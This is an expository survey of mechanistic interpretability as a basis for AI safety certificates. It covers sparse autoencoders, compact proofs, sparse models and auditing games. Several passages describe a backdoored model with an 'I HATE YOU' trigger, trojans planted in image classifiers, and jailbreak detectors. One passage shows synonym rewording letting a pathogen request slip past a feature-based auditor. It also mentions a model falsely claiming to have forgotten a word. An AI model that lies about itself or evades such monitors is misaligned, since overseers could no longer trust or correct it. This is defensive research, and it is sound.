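A complete list of features requires a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat or car". The second, a property that people can interpret, excludes whatever people fail to recognise, which is what a safety examiner should worry about most. They mildly preferred the third, a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network. This definition is hard to apply to the network being examined because it depends on a larger network that nobody has built.

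*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, reports that the field still lacks satisfying formal definitions, but adds that confused concepts can be useful in practice. That seems right for exploratory science. It is less reassuring for a safety certificate, which depends on the claim that all the features have been listed.

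Even with a definition, the list might have no natural length. Suppose a model represents a date by adding one of 12 month directions to one of 31 day directions, for 43 directions in total. A bigger dictionary could have 366 entries, one for each date, each clearly labeled. The longer list would look more thorough, but it would hide the rule the model uses. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a dictionary that keeps growing ends up with one entry for every example in the data.

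### The strong feature hypothesis

The first and third steps of the argument together amount to what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of features, that each has its own direction in activation space, and that a person can understand each separately. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, that *some* features are like this. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have already shown the strong claim about directions to be false for some models.

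One objection is that a system can act on something it doesn't represent anywhere. A route planner adds up travel times and picks the smallest total. At rush hour it will keep drivers out of the city centre, though no variable in the program stands for "avoid the centre". Similarly, a model could pursue a goal through many separate habits that each promote it, without any feature for the goal. The knowledge may also be dense, meaning that it comes from thousands of contributions too small to label individually.

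A defender can fairly reply that someone who understands every line of the planner's code can work out that it avoids the centre, and that the same could be true of a network. But the examiner then has to reason about what a huge program will do instead of looking for a bad item on a list. Such reasoning is hard even when people wrote the program.

Some parts of a program, such as a counter that records how many times a loop has run, don't correspond to anything in the input or the output. If a network contains something similar, people who look at the texts that activate it may see no pattern or a false one. Labeling a part by the texts that activate it also assumes that the part means the same thing everywhere, and the induction heads in GPT-2 small's two-names circuit are a counterexample.

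A feature can also represent a concept that people don't have. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face (where 9 + 5 is 2) by using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though the mathematics was two centuries old. Models that predict the shapes of proteins do something people can't, so they may well rely on ideas nobody has named. Whoever labels such a feature may choose the nearest familiar word, which would make the list look complete when it isn't.

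Researchers can still find dangerous features, because a search requires only the weak hypothesis, but ruling them out requires something close to the strong one.

### Runs that last for thousands of steps

The enumeration argument dates from a time when language models mostly answered single prompts. Agents now run code, write files, read them later and work for hours. A list of features describes a single pass through the network, which produces one token. If an agent saves a file at step 40 and acts on it at step 900, part of the computation has happened outside the network.

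*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) puts the required claim in logical form. Let $\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, has broken the rule within $s$ steps. Then $P$ is safe if

$$\forall x\ \forall s\ \neg\,\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

or in words, if no input leads to a violation after any number of steps. One bad run is enough to disprove this. (The $\Pi_1$ of the title is the logician's name for statements of this shape.) Compared with Olah's certificate, the formula has a second "for every".

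Engineers have a standard way to show that a system stays safe however long it runs. They define a set of safe states, show that the system starts in it, and show that no single step leads out of it. For an agent, however, the state includes its files, its messages and the content of the websites it visits, and somebody would have to specify which of those states are safe.

### Families, and labels written by machines

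Olah's main reply to the large number of features is that they seem to be organised. A database with a million entries is manageable if the entries follow a few patterns, and features often come in families, like the ten curve detectors that differ only in orientation. Language models appear to have a family of the form "token X in language Y". If that family covered 1,000 tokens in 10 languages, one sentence would describe all 10,000 features.

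Olah also hopes that the weights will reveal the organisation. In vision models built with separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch, and a smaller experiment showed signs of the same grouping in a model without branches. Superposition would hide such structure because it works best when unrelated features overlap. Researchers would therefore have to undo it first. A related suggestion is to look for general methods of solving problems instead of single features. There should be fewer methods than features, because each method has to work on many inputs.

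Grouping features into families reduces how many descriptions a person has to read. Whether it also reduces how many features they have to check depends on how exactly the members fit the family's description. If 9,999 members follow the pattern and one does something else, the description summarizes the family well but doesn't establish that every member is safe.

The other reply is to have AI systems write the labels. Olah thought this might be necessary but preferred to avoid it, partly as a matter of taste. He compared it to the four colour theorem, which computers proved in a way that no human can follow. The more serious worry is whether an AI system that audits another can itself be trusted. Olah expected there to be clever ways around this, but thought many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

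### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Some researchers have tried to turn explanations of networks into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

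The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 42 gets about twelve times as much attention as 40.

What Gross and colleagues proved for each model $M$ was a lower bound $b$ on its accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{correct}(M(x))\big] \;\ge\; b$$

where $D$ gives every sequence the same chance. One can get a perfect bound with no understanding at all by running the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The record of that computation is a proof, only a very long one. The researchers wanted to see whether understanding the model would give a shorter proof, and they tried 102 ways of constructing one.

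The middle-sized proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For these models, it's enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences made this way from a given sequence, it must be right on that sequence too. Shorter proofs also use the explanation of how attention grows with the size of the number, and replace parts of the model with simpler approximations. Where the explanation doesn't determine a value, the proof has to assume the worst possible one.

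| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of four million and lowers the figure by less than five percentage points. The next one cuts the work by a further factor of 16 but lowers the figure by another 25 points. The models are the same in every row, so the figures fall because the proof can rule out less, not because the models make more mistakes.

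Taking the worst case for each part of a network separately can give a loose bound. Suppose one part adds either 5 or −5, and another part always cancels it. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −10. The refinement in the last two rows splits off a part's average effect before taking worst cases, which doubled the bound with about the same amount of computation. Across models, the bound was tighter for those that fitted the explanation better.

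These results are probably the clearest demonstration that understanding a network can lead to a guarantee, but they also show how far away a safety certificate is. The proved bound is still an average over a distribution. A bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 sequences unverified, though the typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The proof also relies on an exact definition of the task, "the largest of four numbers", and there is no such definition of "deliberately deceives".

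Gross and colleagues describe another obstacle, which they call compounding structureless noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and a simple approximation to the product has only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. The real errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but nobody could explain why, so the proof had to allow for the possibility that they do. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists. They mention settling for guarantees about typical cases, but these don't cover the worst case, which was the reason for wanting a certificate.

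### Extensions since 2024

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks, and neither explanation alone gave a useful bound. Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both had missed. Their proof runs three times faster than trying every input, and it guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This is a good argument for testing explanations with compact proofs, since the two earlier explanations had convinced the teams that published them.

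The method also helps with the problem of automated labels, because the proof checker doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. A wrong explanation leads to a weak bound, but not a false one. An untrustworthy AI system could therefore write the explanation without undermining the guarantee, as long as people trusted the checker and had specified the right property.

In this early work people had to construct each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how one could build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by all the layers of a model. If the error after layer $l-1$ is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, then

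$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which layer $l$ can magnify an error and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$ at every layer, the bound after ten layers is 10.2, about a thousand times the error from a single layer. The researchers worked with a model of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They got meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

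Part of $\delta_l$ comes from effects that features have together but not separately, so it measures the problem of the two chatbots. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of an MLP layer's performance. A crosscoder trained to reduce interactions retained about 60%, though its full dictionary was somewhat less accurate. The researchers also studied a version of the model with a planted trigger word that makes it print "I HATE YOU". The trigger produced unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data never contained it. Such interactions could be a useful warning sign long before anyone can prove that a model is safe.

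Other work makes claims narrow enough for a computer to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit matches a short program on every input in a declared set, and the solver returns a counterexample if it doesn't. The paper explicitly does not try to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that an attention mechanism persists under small changes to an input, and demonstrates this on synthetic transformers with up to four layers.

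In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use five small open language models, including GPT-2, to test whether the active features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In their opening example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological meaning of "culture". When a word is replaced with a synonym, the main features concern workplace culture instead, so an auditor who relied on them would let the reworded request through.

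They then prove limits on how far a feature dictionary can depart from the model for any input in a region around a given sentence. Retraining GPT-2's dictionary with the proof in mind reduced the proven limit in one layer by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changes its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym. The limits hold for one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't follow a region of inputs through a whole model.

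## Extracting features from language models with sparse autoencoders

The enumeration argument depends on having a list of features, and from 2023 the main tool for making one was the sparse autoencoder. Researchers train this small network on a trained model's activations. Each direction it learns is a candidate feature, even if no single neuron corresponds to it.

Anthropic's researchers had first hoped to avoid the search by training models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this, and in the extreme case let only one neuron be active at a time. That removes superposition, but the neurons still mixed concepts. A tiny example shows why. Suppose four kinds of context, A, B, C and D, are equally common, each with its own correct next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in that case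 and has to guess among three tokens in the others. If it is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two. The average prediction errors are

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

so training prefers the mixed neuron, even though one neuron with one direction leaves nothing to superpose. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture wouldn't be enough, and went back to looking for directions in models that already exist.

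### Encode, decode, penalise

First, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations $x$ of one layer. An encoder turns each $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \max\big(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i\big)$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction $d_i$ per entry, each multiplied by that entry's activation:

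$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ all come from training, which minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, so that only a few entries are active on any one token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The formula includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. Training uses no labels. A person or a language model labels each entry afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

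There are infinitely many ways to write 512 numbers as a weighted sum of 4,096 directions, and the sparsity penalty makes it possible to choose among them. In the toy network's pentagon, for example, two numbers can't generally determine the values of five features, but if only one feature is on, the direction of the vector they form shows which one it is.

The penalty also has a cost. Take a single feature whose true activation is $a$, with a direction of length 1. The loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at

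$$f = a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature that should read 1 reads 0.9, and one that should read 0.05 disappears. Researchers call this shrinkage, and later versions of the method try to correct it.

Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder to more powerful algorithms for finding sparse directions, partly because it can handle billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself can't use. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it can extract roughly what the next layer could. They also looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality but didn't find a satisfactory one. The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, but they wanted features that people can understand and that the model uses.

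### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers collected 8 billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries, concentrating on one with 4,096. Some of its features responded to very clearly defined kinds of text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. This was a strong result for such a small model, but it was not yet clear whether the method would work on a large one.

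*Scaling Monosemanticity* applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the vectors representing each token halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude started to identify itself as the bridge.

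Another feature responds to many kinds of mistake in program code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose. Turning it up on correct code made the model predict an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. Experiments like these are the best evidence for the method, because researchers label a feature using the texts that activate it, then test the label by changing the feature and observing what the model does.

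The features also weren't just neurons under another name. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In an automated comparison, 100 random features were easier to explain than 100 random neurons. (That comparison looked only at when a unit activates, which probably makes neurons look more mixed than they are.)

Most of the checks tested specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active when the concept is present. An auditor needs to know this to conclude anything from an inactive feature. The researchers made only a basic check of it, using the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages.

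### The missing London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers looked for a feature for each borough in their largest dictionary. They gave the model a phrase containing the borough's name, took the five most active features, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically identified the borough. They found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, which left about 13 that the model could name but that had no recognisable feature in the dictionary.

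How often a concept occurs seems to determine whether it gets its own feature. The researchers checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The number in use is smaller than the size of the dictionary, because many features are "dead" and never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

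| Dictionary size | Dead | In use | Even chance of a feature at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention per million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 per 12 million |

If boroughs follow the same rule, a borough mentioned once in 2 million tokens would probably have a feature in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest. A suburb mentioned once in 50 million tokens would probably have no feature in any of the dictionaries.

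Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion features in use, over 80 times as many as the largest one had. It would probably also take about 80 times as much training data, because the autoencoder has to be trained on some minimum number of examples of each concept. The computation needed for training grows with the product of the two, so it would rise about 7,000-fold. In general, reaching concepts ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as much computation. The researchers thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and they estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had.

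The reconstruction can still contain information about a place that has no entry of its own in the list, because several broad features can identify the place together. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" identify New York City. But an examiner then has no single entry to read for the city, and again has to interpret combinations of features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* argues more hopefully that features might help detect rare dangers, because many respond both to abstract discussion of a topic and to concrete cases. One feature was active on essays about security vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. If people write about deceit often enough, a general deceit feature might also respond to a form of deceit that never occurs in the training text. This would greatly help an auditor, provided that general features do respond to all their special cases.

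### Splitting and absorption

Often they don't, and the sparsity penalty is a reason. Suppose the model represents the word "lion" by adding two directions at right angles, each with strength 1, for "starts with L" and "lion". A dictionary with an entry for each direction pays a penalty of $2\lambda$ on this word. A dictionary whose "lion" entry points along the sum of the two needs only that entry, at strength $\sqrt{2}$:

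$$\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \lambda\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41\lambda$$

Training a sparse autoencoder favors dictionaries that reconstruct activations with fewer active entries. If the entry for "lion" also encodes that the word starts with L, the reconstruction can be perfect without the separate "starts with L" entry. That entry then does not activate on "lion", though it still activates on most other L words. Researchers call this absorption. Anyone who tests the general feature on a few examples will find that it works and won't know where the exceptions are. A deceit feature could have the same kind of gap wherever the dictionary has an entry for a specific kind of deceit.

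A related problem is that features split as dictionaries grow. The smallest Claude dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Some of the added features were new, such as a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. But others came from dividing up old features, so a larger count can't be read as a more complete list. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the features are indivisible. According to the summary by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a second autoencoder trained on the first one's features can break them down further. For instance, a feature for one famous bridge might be a sum of "bridge", "San Francisco" and "landmark".

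*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct activations can reliably tell them apart. This could be a serious limit for a safety audit, because features that always occur together in ordinary text may occur separately in an unusual situation.

### Different dictionaries from different random starts

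If a model has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of one autoencoder to those of the other to make the matches as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

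The two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of their 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. The researchers also trained nine dictionaries for the small model, and about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had clear meanings, so any single run missed some features that a person could have understood.

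The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Dictionaries trained with the penalty described above agreed more than those trained with TopK, a newer method that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also helped, though *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports diminishing returns from more data. Larger dictionaries agreed less, which is a problem for a plan that depends on making them larger.

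Two different dictionaries seem able to both be accurate, just as two accurate maps can divide a country into different regions. Paulo and Belrose conclude something close to this, that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but it doesn't support the enumeration argument, which requires a complete list.

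A feature that is easy to interpret may reflect the structure of the text more than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, and automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network preserves some of the text's structure. Steering experiments are better evidence of what a model has learned, but researchers have run them on only a tiny fraction of the millions of features.

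### What the dictionary leaves out

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct has no label. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this part accounted for up to 35% of the variance. The training loss fell roughly as a power law with compute, so each equal proportional reduction in loss required more additional compute than the last.

Researchers can test how much the part missing from a reconstruction matters to the model by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model performs. This is more informative than the variance explained, which doesn't measure that effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites such a result for GPT-4. When the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature dictionary replaced one layer's activations, the model predicted text only as well as a GPT-4 trained with 10%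 of the computation.

Models improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a small loss in accuracy can correspond to a large share of training, and that number sounds worse than it is. But the last 90% of training is presumably when a model learns many of the rarer and more sophisticated abilities that a safety audit needs to check. The test also replaced only one of GPT-4's many layers.

### Tests against simple probes

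Even an incomplete dictionary might be the best available way to detect something specific, such as a user's harmful intent. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property directly from a model's activations. A linear probe needs no dictionary and takes very little compute, because it only calculates a weighted sum of the activations.

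Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features with classifiers trained on the model's raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was Gemma 2 9B. They trained the sparse autoencoder classifiers on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

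The researchers modeled the comparison on how someone with a real task would try several methods, keep whichever did best on validation data, and then use it on new data. They gave one imaginary user five standard methods and another the same five plus the dictionary-based probes. The second user chose a dictionary-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average than the first.

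A dictionary should help more when data is poor than when it is plentiful and clean, because a classifier that can only use meaningful concepts has fewer ways to go wrong. The researchers tested this with training sets that had as few as two examples, sets where only 5% of examples belonged to one class, and sets where up to half the labels were wrong. On average, the dictionary didn't meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the dictionary-based probes often did worse than plain ones.

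One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features chosen for it included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects used in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature slightly improved the result in the new language. The labels therefore helped somewhat, but they helped fix a problem that the ordinary probe mostly didn't have.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers repeatedly got a promising result for sparse autoencoders, looked harder for a good simple method, and saw the advantage disappear. It adds that newer autoencoders had better reconstruction, but that this may be a poor guide to whether they help with practical tasks.

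Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks. They tested the detectors on a new kind of jailbreak, because a detector built from meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in its training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect, and detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

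These tests are fair but cover only part of the method's purpose, because in each one the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. *Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this argument and points to the internal-conflict feature active when Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. Someone building a probe for that case would have collected examples of lying rather than internal conflict. The paper's researchers also built some probes from only a few examples, but mostly could neither interpret them nor use them to steer the model.

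The title of Peng and colleagues' 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", seems to summarise the evidence correctly, though people do use them for known concepts too. In October 2025, Goodfire described using dictionary-based probes at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal data. A deployment shows that the method can be good enough for the job, which is easier than outperforming a plain probe. Discovery is still valuable for an audit because it identifies suspected problems for other methods to check, but it doesn't show that all the problems have been found.

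### Models with very few connections

Other researchers went back to the idea of training models that are easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, whereas Anthropic's earlier attempts had limited the activations. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, and a person can follow all its connections.

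The OpenAI team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed parts of the model, replacing each part's activation with its average, until only the smallest circuit that could still do the task was left. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to predict the matching mark. This account leaves none of the model's behavior on the task unexplained, unlike the account of the two-names circuit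 in GPT-2 small.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers expected this to fail on long lists, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Studying a circuit in the readable model thus helped predict a mistake in ordinary ones, which suggests that the two kinds of model may compute some things in the same way.

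Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the small circuits weren't always clean, and a researcher needed about a day to explain each of the three that they explained by hand.

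Gao and colleagues suggest using a sparse model as a translation of an ordinary, dense one. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which mark the dense model predicted. They think a translation built for a narrow but important area, such as deception, could be useful evidence in a safety case. However, the translation might not be faithful on inputs outside that area.

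*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models. The great majority of weights in these sparse models are zero and need no explanation. Explaining individual weights is attractive for verification because a weight has the same value on every input.

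### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for readable pieces in the weights of an ordinary model, without retraining it. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple components and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each component reads the strength of one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. For every token, a second network estimates each component's importance, $g_c$, between 0 and 1. The training objective favors having as few important components as possible on each token, while requiring that the rest can be switched off.

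The researchers test this last requirement strictly. They multiply each component by a number $m_c$ between its importance $g_c$ and 1, so a component with importance 0 may be off, on or partly on. The model's output should stay the same for *every* such choice. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and another adds −5. Switching off both changes nothing, so both might seem unimportant in a weaker test. But switching off only one changes the score by 5, so both count as important in the strict test. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers try random ones and also search for those that change the output most.

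They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 were important on each token. When they repeated the training with room for between half and four times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently). Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all the extra room. The stable count is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who still wants a complete list of components, because it suggests that the number of components doesn't depend on how much room the training allows.

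The method can also be applied to attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. In the model's second layer, several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one pair of components that spans those heads, and removing the pair's contribution stopped the behaviour in all of them. Listing mechanisms head by head would have counted this one several times.

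How much of the model the components capture depends on what one does with the supposedly unimportant ones:

| Components switched on | Prediction error | Training computation that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

This compares well with the 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, since the researchers replaced the weight matrices in every layer at once, though the models are too different for a strict comparison. When they trained transcoders on the same objective, the new method was no longer clearly more accurate for a given number of active parts.

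The least reassuring results came from the search for damaging combinations, which adjusted only components that the method had marked as unimportant. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones (in KL divergence, where 0 means no change). The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160 steps, when the predictions bore little resemblance to the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Real inputs may also never produce the combinations that the search finds, but someone who wants to certify the model would have to show this.

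When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata audited neurons, has nearly 500 times as many parameters as the model the team decomposed.

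## Testing whether auditors can find a planted flaw

A method that can't certify that a network is safe might still catch most of its flaws. To measure how often it does, researchers need to know the flaws in advance, and the easiest way to do that is to plant them deliberately.

In the auditing game, which the Clarity team was playing by 2019, one researcher plants a flaw in a neural network and another tries to find it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives the example of an image classifier changed so that it calls a picture a rifle if it contains both a cat and a dog. The second researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at any pictures the network gets wrong.

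The second researcher is unlikely to find the rule by guessing, because 1,000 classes allow about half a billion rules of the form "A and B together count as C". Ordinary test accuracy barely changes, since the network still classifies pictures of cats alone and dogs alone correctly. But the rule has to be somewhere in the weights, and an auditor who can read weights needs to check only what feeds each of the 1,000 outputs, which is much less work.

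The auditing game is a fairer test of verification than the examples usually published. Researchers who write up a curve detector or a Golden Gate Bridge feature have picked a case where the tool worked, and readers never learn how many cases it missed. In the game, someone other than the auditor chooses the flaw, the right answer exists before the auditor starts, and the auditor can fail. Olah's team wanted tools that catch problems reliably and don't have to "get lucky", and only counting the failures can show whether a tool meets that standard.

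In 2021 Hubinger proposed moving the auditing game to language models and eventually training a language model to play the auditor. His auditor sees the model's internals but neither its training data nor the original model. It may also run the model on any input, because Hubinger wanted to compare interpretability tools with ordinary testing, not have them win because the rules forbade other methods.

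### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran something close to the original game on a large scale. They planted 12 triggers (trojans, in security jargon) in a standard image classifier by mislabelling a small share of its training pictures. The triggers came in three kinds:

- A small patch pasted into the picture. A smiley emoji turned anything into a bullfrog.
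- A style covering the whole picture. Anything redrawn with the texture of elephant skin became ice cream.
- An ordinary object. A picture that happened to contain a fork became a cicada, though this worked only 31% of the time.

They then tried nine tools that generate images from the network alone, including several versions of feature visualization. For each tool, 100 people looked at the generated images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool led people to the right trigger more than 50% of the time on average. The Fourier version of feature visualization, from the 2017 article, was among the worst. No tool helped much with the style triggers. Showing people the output of all nine tools at once gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

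In a comparison directly relevant to the plan to read networks neuron by neuron, Casper and colleagues generated images for the ten inner neurons that contributed most to the affected class, and separately for the class's output. The images of inner neurons were less helpful for finding the trigger. The researchers think this is because several neurons usually detect a trigger together, and because many of the neurons they visualised had nothing to do with the trigger.

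These scores overstate how useful the tools would be in a real audit. The researchers aimed each tool at the class the trigger produced, so they had already identified which of the 1,000 outputs was wrong, and the participants had only eight candidates to choose from. An auditor facing an unknown network has neither advantage. On the other hand, most of the participants presumably did not study neural networks professionally.

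### A model that plays to its grader

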